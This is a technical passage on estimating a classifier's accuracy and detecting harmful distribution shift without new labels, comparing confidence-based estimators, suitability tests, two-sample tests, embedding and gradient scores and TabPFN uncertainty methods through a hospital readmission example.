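Suppose the hospital's model starts with 90% average confidence and 90% accuracy. After a shift, its average confidence falls to 86% and its accuracy falls to 72%.

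| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| Accuracy (unknown to the hospital) | 90% | 72% | −18 points |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 points | 14 points | +14 points |

Both estimators give a new accuracy of 86%, so they show only 4 points of an 18-point loss. With the 4.8-point margin that Nguyen and colleagues use, the hospital would classify this shift as benign.

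The same 4-point fall could still set off an alarm. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 1,000 patients varies by only about 0.3 points between unshifted batches, far less than 4. But a batch with an average confidence of 86% and an unchanged accuracy of 90% would set off the same alarm, so average confidence can be sensitive to shifts and still be a poor guide to whether they are harmful.

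Guillory and colleagues also tried a version that allows the gap between confidence and accuracy to change. It fits a regression line from falls in confidence to falls in accuracy, using several labelled datasets that have shifted. If accuracy had fallen 4.5 points for every point of confidence in past shifts, the line would correctly predict an 18-point loss of accuracy from the 4-point fall in confidence. The hospital would need labelled examples of past shifts to fit such a line, and the next shift would have to follow the same pattern.

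### Estimating precision and recall

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends the idea from accuracy to other measures. The monitoring company NannyML offers it in an open-source Python library. For two classes, *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives formulas for the expected numbers of true and false positives and negatives. If $r_i$ is the predicted risk of patient $i$, and the hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a risk of at least $t$, they are

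$$\widehat{TP} = \sum_{r_i \ge t} r_i, \qquad \widehat{FP} = \sum_{r_i \ge t} (1 - r_i), \qquad \widehat{FN} = \sum_{r_i < t} r_i, \qquad \widehat{TN} = \sum_{r_i < t} (1 - r_i).$$

Suppose four patients have risks of 80%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the threshold is 30%. The nurse visits the first two, and the expected number of them who return is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. For the other two, the expected number is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The estimated precision, the share of visited patients who return, is 1.2 / 2 = 60%. The estimated recall, the share of returning patients whom the nurse visited, is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.3) = 80%.

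These estimates require the model's scores to be calibrated on current cases. Calibration on last year's cases isn't enough. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, states the condition separately for each predicted class. If, among current cases with a given predicted class, predictions with score $s$ are correct with probability $s$ for every $s$, then the average score equals the share of correct predictions in that class. This follows from averaging over the scores.

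To see why the separation by class matters, suppose better home care lowers every patient's true risk by 10 points, the predictions stay the same, and the nurse visits half of the patients. The estimated share who return is then 10 points too high among visited patients, and the estimated share who stay home is 10 points too low among the others. These errors cancel out in the estimate of accuracy, which is correct, but the estimate of precision is 10 points too high.

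*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on risk decisions in finance, calls confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) circular because it becomes less reliable when monitoring is most needed. CBPE typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

For numerical targets, the variance of the predictive distribution can replace confidence. If the distributions are correct, their average variance equals the expected squared error of the predicted means. Like estimates based on confidence, this one is too optimistic when the model underestimates its uncertainty.

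### Counting the predictions below a threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not assume a constant gap. ATC sets a threshold on old labelled data so that the share of predictions with confidence below it equals the error rate on that data. The share of predictions below the same threshold on new data is the estimated error rate.

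For example, suppose the hospital's model is right for 160 of 200 held-back patients and wrong for 40. The hospital sorts the patients by confidence and sets the threshold at 63%, because 40 of them are below it. If 60 of the next 200 patients are below 63%, the estimated error rate is 30% and the estimated accuracy is 70%. ATC assumes only that the number of patients below the threshold stays equal to the number of wrong predictions, not that they are the same patients.

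This allows the estimate to move much more than average confidence does. In the example with the 18-point loss, suppose that 18% of patients drop from 92% to 70% confidence and all others stay the same. Average confidence falls by 4 points. With a threshold of 75%, the ATC estimate falls by 18 points, which matches the actual loss, but with a threshold of 65% it doesn't change. The estimate is accurate only if the right number of patients cross the threshold, and there is no general reason to expect that.

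Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in one artificial case, where a linear classifier uses one genuine feature and one spurious feature that correlates with the label in the old data. ATC still estimates accuracy correctly if this correlation becomes weaker or stronger, but it overestimates accuracy if the range of the genuine feature shrinks.

### What the original tests measured

Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on 12 types of network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They fitted the regression lines on artificially corrupted photos, then tested them on six datasets with natural shifts, a kind of shift not used in the fitting. These datasets included sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy.

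| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 points |
| Average confidence | 9.2 points |
| Difference in entropy, with regression | 7.5 points |
| DoC, without regression | 7.2 points |
| DoC, with regression | 5.0 points |

An error of 5 points is small compared with an average loss of 23 points. But it is about as large as the 4.8-point margin, so an estimator with this error can't reliably distinguish harmful moderate losses from harmless ones. DoC also did worse than average confidence on two of eight artificial corruptions, both types of blur. On a set of photos selected because a network had misclassified them, accuracy fell by 87 points on average, and DoC with regression was off by 39 points.

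Garg and colleagues compared average confidence, DoC without regression, ATC and other methods on a wider range of images and texts, before and after temperature scaling fitted on old data. The table below gives average errors in percentage points. Its ATC column uses entropy rather than confidence as the score.

| Data and type of shift | Average confidence, unscaled | Average confidence, scaled | DoC, scaled | ATC, scaled |
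|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes | 18.3 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row. All methods did far worse on new subtypes, where the labels stay the same but the images show kinds of animals or objects absent from training. The hospital faces a similar change when patients arrive with an illness that none of the labelled patients had.

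The regression version of DoC did not solve this problem. When Garg and colleagues fitted its line on shifts that kept the same subtypes of living things and applied it to shifts with new subtypes, the average error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any regression. A line fitted on one kind of shift was a poor fit for the other.

Scaled average confidence and DoC are almost equal in most rows, as expected if scaling removes most of the gap on old data. The satellite images are an exception. Temperature scaling adjusts only one constant and does not directly minimize the average gap, so it can leave a sizeable gap, which DoC then subtracts.

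These results from 2021 and 2022 concern networks trained for one task, not PFNs, so they may not carry over to tables. One difference is clear without a test. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences, so ATC gives the same estimate with or without it, and whether it uses confidence or entropy.

### The suitability filter

A drop in estimated accuracy from 80% to 78% could be a real loss or chance. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the estimate into a statistical test. The user chooses a margin $m$, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.

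The method needs labelled old rows that were not used in training. For some of these rows, it computes 12 signals from the model's outputs, including confidence, entropy, energy and the difference between the two highest logits. It then fits a logistic regression to predict from these signals whether the model's prediction is right. The method applies this regression to other old rows and to the new batch, and averages the predicted probabilities of being right for each set. The averages, $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$, estimate the model's accuracy on the old and new data.

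The final step is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. Its null hypothesis is that the new batch is worse by more than the margin, $\mu_{\text{new}} < \mu_{\text{old}} - m$. The test statistic comes from Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}} + m}{\sqrt{s_{\text{new}}^2 / n_{\text{new}} + s_{\text{old}}^2 / n_{\text{old}}}}$$

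Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities and $n$ is the number of rows. At the 5% level, the filter returns "suitable" if $t$ is above about 1.65 and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the averages are 80% and 79%, the margin is 3 points and both standard deviations are 15 points. With 1,000 rows on each side, $t$ is 3.0 and the filter returns "suitable", but with 100 rows, $t$ is 0.9 and it returns "inconclusive".

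An ordinary shift test would give no alarm in either case. The non-inferiority test treats the model as degraded until there is enough evidence otherwise, so a small batch doesn't count as evidence that everything is fine. This seems the better default for a hospital, provided the averages are accurate.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter, with a margin of zero, on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. On satellite images from later years or other regions, 91.9% of its decisions were right, and it called 1.8% of the unsuitable batches suitable (its false positive rate). Nearly three in four of these batches were unsuitable, so a filter that always answered "inconclusive" would already have been right almost 75% of the time.

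Across all tests on satellite images, the filter never approved a batch whose accuracy was more than 3 points lower, and it approved over 80% of batches whose accuracy was more than 3 points higher. The nearly 29,000 experiments reused three trained models and 46 batches in different combinations with the old data, so they provide much less evidence than that many independent experiments would.

The 12 signals would also add less on a table with two classes than on images with many classes. With two classes, nine of the signals, including entropy and the difference between the logits, are functions of confidence alone. The other three (energy, the mean logit and the highest logit) also depend on the overall level of the logits. If the model provides only probabilities, all 12 reduce to one number per row.

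The filter's guarantee against false approvals also depends on the gap. Let $\delta_{\text{old}}$ and $\delta_{\text{new}}$ be the amounts by which the estimated accuracies exceed the true ones. Pouget and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if one replaces the margin with

$$m' = m + \delta_{\text{old}} - \delta_{\text{new}}.$$

In the example with the 18-point loss, the gaps were 0 and 14 points. If the regression reproduces the model's confidence and the hospital accepts a loss of 5 points, the corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 14 = −9 points. The new batch would need an estimated accuracy of at least 99% to pass, but its estimate is 86%. The hospital needs new labels to calculate this margin, because it can't measure the new gap without them. Pouget and colleagues left the margin uncorrected in their experiments and state that there is no guarantee without this information.

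### Two groups with the same confidence

A model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still give no warning when accuracy falls. Suppose the hospital has two groups of patients. The model's confidence has the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 80%, but its predictions are right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B.

| Batch | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
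|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| One quarter A, three quarters B | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Only B | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Only A | 80% | 90% | −10 points |

If the old data are an even mix of patients from groups A and B, the model looks calibrated. When only patients from group B arrive, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% but confidence doesn't change. Average confidence, DoC and ATC all still give an estimate of 80%, in ATC's case because the same share of patients is below the threshold. No formula that uses only the model's confidence could do better, because the confidences have the same distribution in both batches.

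The suitability filter fails more seriously here if its signals are also the same in both groups. With 1,000 rows on each side, a margin of 3 points and the same standard deviations as before, $t$ is 4.5, so the filter would classify the batch as suitable. Energy could help if group B had lower logits overall, but only if the model provides such logits.

This is a pure covariate shift, since a patient from group B is as likely to return as before. It is harmful because the errors for the two groups no longer cancel out.

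Average confidence would remain a good estimate of accuracy under any covariate shift if the model's confidence were correct for every combination of column values. Each patient would then contribute the right probability to the average, no matter how common such patients became. For a PFN, this assumption is reasonable when the new rows resemble the support set and the pretraining prior covers the table well. The worst-group results of de Melo Costa and colleagues suggest that it fails for some groups of predictions, especially in noisy tables.

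Label shift can lower accuracy with little change in average confidence, even if the model's probabilities were correct for every group before the shift. In the earlier example, a test result was present in 40% of readmitted patients and 10% of the others, and the model predicted "no readmission" for everyone. If the readmission rate rises from 10% to 20%, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The model's confidence for each type of patient stays the same, and the share of patients with the test result only rises from 13% to 16%, so average confidence only falls from 90% to 89.3%. Pouget and colleagues therefore limit their method to covariate shift.

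### Recalibration, multicalibration and reweighting

Ordinary recalibration on old data can't repair the example with groups A and B because the model is already calibrated on the even mix. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling also treat two patients with the same outputs in the same way, whichever group they belong to. Recalibration does help when a model is overconfident everywhere. In Garg and colleagues' results, it cut the error of average confidence on new ImageNet images from 18 points to 6, but on new subtypes of living things, 26 points of error remained.

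Multicalibration is a stricter requirement. It demands correct probabilities at every level of confidence within every group $G$ from a chosen collection:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = v,\; x \in G) = v$$

A typical algorithm searches labelled data for a group and a level of confidence where the average confidence differs from the accuracy. It shifts the confidences of those rows by the difference and repeats the search until it finds no large differences. In the example, it would raise the confidence for group A to about 90% on average and lower it for group B to about 70%. A batch of only group B rows would then have an average confidence of 70%, and the estimate would be right.

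Pouget and colleagues recommend multicalibration when the new data are a subpopulation of the old data, such as applicants with short credit histories. This applies to the hospital only if the recorded columns distinguish the groups. If group B consists of patients who live alone and no column records this, the algorithm can't find them.

It also needs a lot of labelled data. Measuring an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 256 rows. With 20 separate groups and five levels of confidence, that comes to 25,600 rows, about five times as many as the hospital has. The hospital could use fewer groups, but then it has to guess which differences will matter later. It also has no labelled rows for correcting the confidence on kinds of patients missing from the old data.

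We can also estimate accuracy without using confidence, by giving more weight to old labelled rows that resemble the new ones. The weights often come from a second classifier trained to distinguish old rows from new ones. If there are equally many old and new rows, and $c(x)$ is the classifier's probability that row $x$ is new, the weight of an old row is $c(x) / (1 - c(x))$. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) includes this method in a comparison on tabular data with XGBoost models.

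When the new batch contains only group B, an ideal classifier would give old rows from group A zero probability of coming from the new batch. It would give rows from group B a probability of two thirds, because the new batch has twice as many of them as the old data. The weights are therefore 0 and 2, and the weighted accuracy on the old rows is the accuracy in group B, 70%. This works only if the columns distinguish the two groups. Garg and colleagues tested a version that derives the weights from the model's confidence alone. On new subtypes of living things, its error was 27 points after scaling, no better than that of the estimate from average confidence.

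Reweighting is valid only under covariate shift, because it assumes that similar patients still have the same outcomes. It also becomes unreliable when few old rows resemble the new ones, since the estimate then depends on a handful of patients with very large weights.

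## Alarms based on inputs, embeddings and gradients

The classifier that supplies these weights can also serve as an alarm. If it distinguishes old patients from new ones better than chance, the two groups differ in some way. This alarm tests for novelty, so it can show that the data have changed but doesn't estimate the model's accuracy. The classifier can use the table's columns, the model's outputs or the model's intermediate activations.

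### Testing whether two sets of rows differ

A two-sample test measures how much a set of new rows differs from a set of old ones, then compares this difference with what chance would produce if both sets came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests on images.

A domain classifier learns to tell old rows from new ones, using half of each for training. The test statistic is its accuracy on the other halves. If nothing has changed, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of 50%. With 100 old and 100 new rows held back, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the accuracy is above roughly 57%.

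Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no training. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})} + \overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}, \qquad k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of different rows, and Rabanser and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points. If the old and new rows come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 within the old rows, 0.64 within the new ones and 0.55 between the two, the result is 0.14. To judge whether 0.14 is large, one pools all the rows, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. The alarm goes off if the original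 value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones.

Black-box shift detection runs the test on the model's predicted probabilities instead of the inputs. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's probability in the old and new rows:

$$Z = \sup_z \,\bigl|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

The method runs one test per class, so with $K$ classes it raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 5% divided by $K$. With two classes, a single test is enough because one probability determines the other. For 128 old and 128 new rows, the gap must then exceed about 0.17 to raise an alarm.

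Rabanser and colleagues applied ten kinds of artificial shift, including noise, rotations and the removal of images from one class, to two image collections. The table shows the average share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level for different numbers of new images.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
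| MMD on pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on pixels compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Black-box shift detection | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Black-box shift detection did best with 100 or more images, and it needs only the outputs that a deployed classifier already produces. With 100 images, however, it still missed more than half of the shifts. It caught 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten.

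The theory behind the method concerns label shift. If the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class) is invertible, a change in class frequencies must change the distribution of its predictions. But this change can be small. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, the method detected the removal in 7% of cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

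The hospital has the same problem. In the earlier example where readmissions doubled and accuracy fell by 10 points, the share of patients with the test result rose only from 13% to 16%. The model gives one risk to these patients and another to everyone else, so the gap $Z$ is only 0.03. The hospital would need about 4,100 patients on each side for a gap this small to reach the 5% threshold.

All three methods were designed as shift alarms. Rabanser and colleagues tested them only on image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues later ran them on PFNs, applying the domain classifier and MMD to the network's internal vectors rather than the table's columns.

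### Distances in the embedding space

The embedding $h(x)$ of a row is the vector that the network's last layers turn into a prediction. It combines the row's column values with information from the support set. If a new patient's embedding is far from those of the support rows, the patient differs from those rows in a way that may be more relevant to the prediction than differences in raw column values.

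The Mahalanobis distance measures how far away it lies in units of the usual spread. One fits a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the support embeddings, and scores each new row by its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s(x) = \min_c\; (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Nguyen and colleagues computed the score for 50 unshifted batches of 128 rows and set the threshold so that 5% of these batches crossed it. With a PFN, it is important to use query batches for this, because only support rows come with labels, so support and query rows can have different embeddings even if nothing has changed.

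Suppose the embedding has 20 independent, roughly normal dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and there is only one class. The squared distance then averages 20, and the average over 128 patients varies by about 0.6 between batches, which puts the threshold near 20.9. Now suppose a hospital's new billing system shifts every patient by three standard deviations along one dimension that the network's last layers ignore. The average squared distance rises to 29 and the alarm goes off, although every prediction is unchanged.

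Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, from the row to the mean $\mu$ of all support embeddings. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, both distances use the same covariance matrix. If the class means coincide along the billing dimension, the move adds 9 to both distances, and the subtraction cancels it.

The subtraction also has a cost, which is easiest to see with two equally common classes. Let $\delta$ be half the difference between the class means. The score simplifies to

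$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta \;-\; 2\,\bigl|(h(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta\bigr|.$$

The last term is the absolute value of the log-odds that linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier, would assign to the row. In this case, relative Mahalanobis distance is a constant minus the confidence of a simple classifier trained on the embeddings. It raises fewer alarms over irrelevant novelty but, like the confidence alarms, it cannot separate two groups of patients for whom confidence is equal but accuracy differs.

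The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from a new row's embedding to the five closest support embeddings. It requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it does not rescale the dimensions, so a few dimensions with large values can dominate it. It also depends on how densely the support rows cover a region, so a rare but predictable type of patient can have a higher score than a common type that the model often gets wrong.

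Averages of such distances can miss shifts that a two-sample test would detect. If the hospital stops admitting unusual cases, the average distance of new patients from the centre falls. An alarm that responds only to large distances would miss this change, but MMD would detect it.

These distances were designed to flag single unfamiliar inputs to an ordinary trained classifier, not gradual change in a stream of tables. Nguyen and colleagues turned them into batch alarms and tested them on TabPFN and TabICL. They did the same with virtual-logit matching, which adds the energy score to the length of the embedding's component outside the classifier's main directions.

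### Why harmless changes set off these alarms

False alarms can come from a change that the model ignores, as in the billing example, or from a change in patient mix that the model handles well. Suppose that group A from the earlier example, with an accuracy of 90%, consists of patients under 65, and group B, with an accuracy of 70%, consists of older patients. A domain classifier that is given only the age group is most accurate when it labels patients from the group whose share has grown as new.

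| Share of new patients under 65 | Domain classifier's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 88% |
| 10% | 70% | 72% |

An accuracy of 70% is far above the 57% threshold for 200 rows, so the alarm goes off in the last two cases. Its score is the same in both, although the model has gained 8 points in one and lost 8 in the other. To tell them apart, the hospital would need to know which group the model makes more mistakes on. The old labels could provide this information, but the domain classifier does not use them.

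A test on US census data gave a similar result. Nguyen and colleagues gave TabPFN labelled rows for men and had it predict which women had a high income. The two groups differed sharply in working hours, occupation and capital gains, but the women's incomes were easier to predict, and accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.4%. MMD, the domain classifier, Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score all raised an alarm on every batch, while relative Mahalanobis distance raised no alarm on 69% of them.

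Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. They trained a classifier on photos of objects seen from angles of 0 to 175 degrees and evaluated it on angles of 180 to 355 degrees. The shift tests detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. They also found a shift in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as randomly split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. A test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm accuracy.

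The MNIST result also shows a drawback of p-values. With enough rows, a two-sample test can detect a difference of any size. A domain classifier with 200 held-out rows needs an accuracy of about 57% to raise an alarm, but with 10,000 rows it needs only 51%. A hospital that pools a year of patients would almost certainly get an alarm, because winter patients differ from summer patients and coding practices change. It could instead raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds a minimum size, but the table of age groups shows that size predicts harm poorly.

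Rescaling and re-encoding are harder to judge. Suppose a software update changes the hospital bill from euros to cents. Tests on the columns would detect this immediately, but if the bill has little bearing on readmission, the predictions would hardly change. If the update instead changes length of stay from days to hours, the tests raise the same alarm, but a three-day stay looks like a 72-day stay and the predictions probably suffer. In both cases the alarm is a useful check on the data pipeline, but it does not show whether the predictions have suffered.

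### Gradient norms

Gradients might seem to offer more, since they measure how the model's own loss responds to its weights. The best-known gradient score, GradNorm, asks how strongly a training step would change the last layer if the target were total uncertainty. For a row with predicted probabilities $p$ and embedding $h$, it computes the gradient of the divergence between $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every class the same probability. The gradient is the outer product of two vectors, so its norm is a product of two lengths:

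$$\nabla_W\, \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p) = (p - u)\,h^\top, \qquad s(x) = \lVert p - u \rVert \cdot \lVert h \rVert$$

A low score is suspicious. With two classes, the first factor is 0.57 for a row predicted with 90% confidence and 0.14 for an unfamiliar row predicted with 60% confidence. This factor only measures confidence, so any new information has to come from the second factor, the length of the embedding. If both embeddings have length 10, the scores are 5.7 and 1.4. But if the unfamiliar row's embedding has length 40, its score is also 5.7 and it looks as normal as the confident row. To set a threshold, one can average the score over each unshifted batch and take the 5th percentile of these averages.

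GradOrth starts from the same product but keeps only the embedding. It finds the main directions $V_k$ of the old embeddings and measures how much of the new embedding lies along them:

$$s(x) = \lVert V_k^\top h(x) \rVert$$

If old embeddings vary mostly along the first of two axes, a row at (5, 0) scores 5 and a row at (3, 4) scores 3, although both have length 5. The second row is more suspicious because much of its embedding points in an unusual direction. This form of the method doesn't compute a gradient, so it belongs with the embedding distances. A harmless change that moves patients out of the usual directions would trigger the alarm as easily as a harmful one.

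Like the distances, both scores began as detectors of single unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues tested both as batch alarms on PFNs, along with two related methods, WeiPer and GAIA. WeiPer adds random noise to the weights of the last layer and measures how much confidence remains. GAIA originally counted internal channels whose gradient was exactly zero. Such zeros are common with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. The decoder of a PFN uses a smoother function, so Nguyen and colleagues replaced the count with the average size of the gradient. Methods that rely on a detail of one architecture may not be justified in another. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the question that Nguyen and colleagues had studied, and these agents also tried signals from inside the model, without success.

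### Attention to the support set

A PFN's attention weights show how much it draws on each support row for a given query row, an internal signal that an ordinary classifier lacks. With 5,000 patients in the support set, most of the weight may fall on ten of them if a new patient resembles those ten, but it might spread over all 5,000 if the new patient resembles none of them.

Nguyen and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this, based on a theorem by Thomas Nagler about PFNs with a single attention layer. The weight of support row $s_j$ for query $x$ is

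$$\alpha_j \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(v(x)^\top W s_j\bigr),$$

where $v(x)$ is an encoding of the query and $W$ a learned matrix. If no support row is especially similar to the query, the exponent is about the same for all of them and the weights are nearly equal. The embedding then becomes a plain average over the support set. In the limit, all far-away queries get the same embedding and the same prediction, whatever their columns contain.

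An alarm could therefore compute the effective number of support rows behind a prediction, $1/\sum_j \alpha_j^2$. This is 10 if ten rows share the weight equally and 5,000 if all 5,000 do. A rise in the batch average would suggest that the new patients have few close matches.

But under this formula, attention does not always flatten with distance. Suppose the exponent is the query's value times the support row's value, and there are two support rows with values of 1 and 2. A query of 1 gives them weights of 27% and 73%. A query of 10 is much further from both, yet it puts more than 99.99% of the weight on the second row. Attention has become sharper, with the effective number of rows falling from 1.7 to 1. Real networks usually limit the size of their encodings, which reduces this effect but does not rule it out.

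The evidence from real models is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues gave TabPFN support rows from low elevations and queries from high ones, using forest data from Colorado, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 7%. The average entropy of its predictions on the high-elevation rows was 1.48, not far below the maximum of 1.95 for seven classes, which fits with predictions collapsing towards an average. When the data shifted from emergency to planned hospital admissions, entropy fell from 0.318 to 0.297 and accuracy rose by 2 percentage points.

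Nguyen and colleagues call the extension to models with many layers an open problem, and they use the argument to explain their own detector, not as an alarm. None of the 15 methods they compared with their detector uses attention weights, so this evidence doesn't show how well an alarm based on attention weights would work on a PFN.

### Sensitivity to added context

Without retraining, a PFN can also repeat its prediction with fewer support rows. If a patient's predicted risk still changes substantially as rows are added, the support set does not contain enough information to estimate that risk reliably. *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN* (Fortini, Ng and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a formula for epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data because a patient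 with a true 20% risk of returning may or may not return.

Their method puts the support rows in random order and asks TabPFN for a prediction after each one. Let $P_k$ be the predicted risk for a given patient after $k$ rows, and $\Delta_k = P_k - P_{k-1}$ the change caused by row $k$. The epistemic variance and the 95% interval for the risk are

$$V_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2 \Delta_k^2, \qquad P_n \pm 1.96 \sqrt{V_n / n}.$$

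The factor $k^2$ compensates for later rows moving the prediction less. Suppose the model predicted the readmission rate among the rows so far. Row $k$ would then change the prediction by $(y_k - P_{k-1})/k$, where $y_k$ is 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 if not. Multiplying by $k$ gives the prediction error $y_k - P_{k-1}$, and the average of its square is about $P(1-P)$. With 400 patients and a readmission rate of 20%, $V_n$ is about 0.16 and the interval runs from about 16% to 24%, the same as the textbook interval for a proportion. The formula extends this calculation to models whose way of learning from rows has no simple description.

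Fortini and colleagues prove that the interval becomes correct for large support sets if the predictions are nearly a martingale, meaning that the expected change from the next row is close to zero, and if the changes settle into a stable pattern. They do not claim that TabPFN meets these conditions exactly. On simulated data, they report that the intervals contain the true probability nearly as often as their nominal level implies.

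This coverage concerns the true risk, which is known in a simulation but never observed in a hospital. It therefore differs from the coverage of prediction intervals for outcomes such as length of stay. It also assumes that the support rows and the new row come from the same process. After a concept shift, adding more of the old support rows would only narrow the interval around the old risk.

For classification, the method can also split the entropy of a prediction into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. In the earlier example with two recipes, which gave a patient risks of 20% and 70%, the entropy of the combined 25% risk is 0.56. The aleatoric part is the average entropy under the two recipes, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.51. The epistemic part is the remaining 0.05. Ordinary confidence depends only on the total, so it cannot distinguish a patient who is inherently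 unpredictable from one the model knows little about.

Fortini and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from a logistic regression with one input column and up to 200 support rows. The aleatoric part was highest at the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely. The epistemic part was highest for inputs outside the range of the support set, and for most inputs it fell as rows were added. In this simple case, the epistemic part behaves as a novelty alarm should.

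It may not hold for every unfamiliar patient. If no support row is relevant to a patient, adding rows may not change the prediction. Every $\Delta_k$ and the width of the interval would then be zero, so the least familiar patient would appear to have the most certain prediction. This is less likely in a logistic regression, because every row helps determine the slope, which affects predictions everywhere.

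The method also takes one forward pass per support row, which is 5,000 passes for the hospital. By default, each pass averages 64 versions of the table with the columns in different orders. Fortini and colleagues put the total time at seconds or minutes for tables of up to 10,000 rows, and one series of passes can cover a batch of new patients.

Fortini and colleagues aimed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty for a single prediction, not to detect shift. A hospital could average the epistemic uncertainty over each batch and calibrate a threshold on old batches, but their paper does not propose this test. Nguyen and colleagues did not include this signal in their comparison.

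### Diagnostic heads on an outlier-detection model

Repeated passes take a lot of compute, so another approach trains a small extra network to predict their result. *FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) does this for FoMo-0D, a PFN that detects outliers instead of predicting a column. FoMo-0D receives normal rows as context and scores how abnormal a new row is. Its developers pretrained it on artificial clusters of points, taking normal points from the central 90% region of these clusters and outliers from wider versions of the same clusters, outside that region.

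FoMo-X leaves the pretrained network unchanged and attaches two small networks, called heads, to the embedding of each new row. The severity head sorts rows into four levels, from clearly normal to clearly abnormal. The uncertainty head estimates how stable the outlier score is. It is trained to predict, from a single pass, how much that score varies under Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off.

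Both heads train on simulated tables, so their targets can be computed in advance. The severity level comes from each point's likelihood under the clusters that generated it, and the other target comes from the slow dropout procedure. Klüttermann and colleagues report that the heads accurately recover these targets on synthetic and real benchmarks and add almost no computing time.

However, matching the target closely is only as useful as the target itself. Fortini and colleagues argue that quantifying uncertainty about a transformer's weights is a category error, because the weights stay the same for every table and the open question is which process generated this particular one. Their examples don't include dropout, but it also perturbs the network and seems open to the same objection. A stable score shows that the network's predictions are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

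Klüttermann and colleagues designed the heads to help people decide which flagged rows to investigate first, not as a shift alarm. FoMo-0D is a PFN, but it doesn't predict readmission, so it has no readmission accuracy to track. One could give it the hospital's old patient records as context and watch the average severity of new batches, but this would be another novelty alarm. It would respond to a new group of patients whether or not they made readmission predictions less accurate.

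The training recipe could in principle also produce a head that estimates errors under shift directly. A head can learn any quantity that the simulator provides, and a simulator for a predictive PFN provides the true labels needed to check each prediction. The simulated tables would have to include query rows from changed processes, and the head's accuracy would still depend on how closely those changes resemble the one that the hospital eventually encounters.

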